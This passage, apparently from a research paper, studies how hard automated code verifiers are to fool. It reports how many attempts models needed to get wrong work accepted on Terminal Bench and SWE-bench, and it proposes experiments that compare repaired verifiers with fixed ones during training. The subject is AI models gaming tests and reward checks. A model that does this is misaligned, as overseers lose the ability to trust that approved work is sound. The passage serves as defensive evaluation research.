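We could measure how hard a verifier is to fool by the average amount of computation an attacker needs to get one false accept. In Zeng and colleagues' Terminal Bench results, Claude Opus 5 with access to the code needed 1.04 attempts per success before the first round of repair and 1.58 after the fifteenth. Without the code, the number of attempts rose from 3.3 to 8.3, with most of the increase in the first five rounds. Attackers also improve. Rajan found that a newer model got wrong patches accepted on more than twice as many SWE-bench tasks as an older one. These results come from different benchmarks, so we can't tell from them whether verifiers or attackers are ahead.

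A proper comparison would test successive versions of a verifier against successive generations of models. The attackers should be models that took no part in the repairs, and they should have the verifier's code, its verdicts and many more than three attempts. Repair is ahead if each new generation needs more attempts to defeat the current verifier than the previous generation needed to defeat the previous version. The share of honest work that passes must stay level, because a verifier can become impossible to defeat by rejecting everything, as the uncorrected KernelBench run nearly did. The tasks also have to include some that the attacker can rarely solve honestly. On Terminal Bench, an honest attempt by Claude Opus 5 passes 91.2% of the time, so cheating already takes more attempts than honest work, even with the code. On a task that it solves once in a thousand attempts, cheating at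 1.58 attempts per exploit would take far fewer.

The kinds of exploit matter as well as their number. Suppose a repaired verifier still accepts 200 attacks, and 10 of them are the only examples of their kind. By a standard statistical estimate, the chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind is about 10 in 200, or 5%. If that chance falls from round to round, the fixer is running out of new kinds of exploit to find, whereas if it stays level, each patch has mostly moved the attackers to another exploit.

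Zeng and colleagues leave repair during reinforcement learning for future work. An experiment could train two copies of a model on increasingly difficult tasks, one against a fixed verifier and one against a verifier that a hacker-fixer loop repairs every few dozen training steps, and audit a random sample of the approved work from each. Repair would be keeping up if the share of approved work that was flawed rose for the first copy but stayed level for the second.
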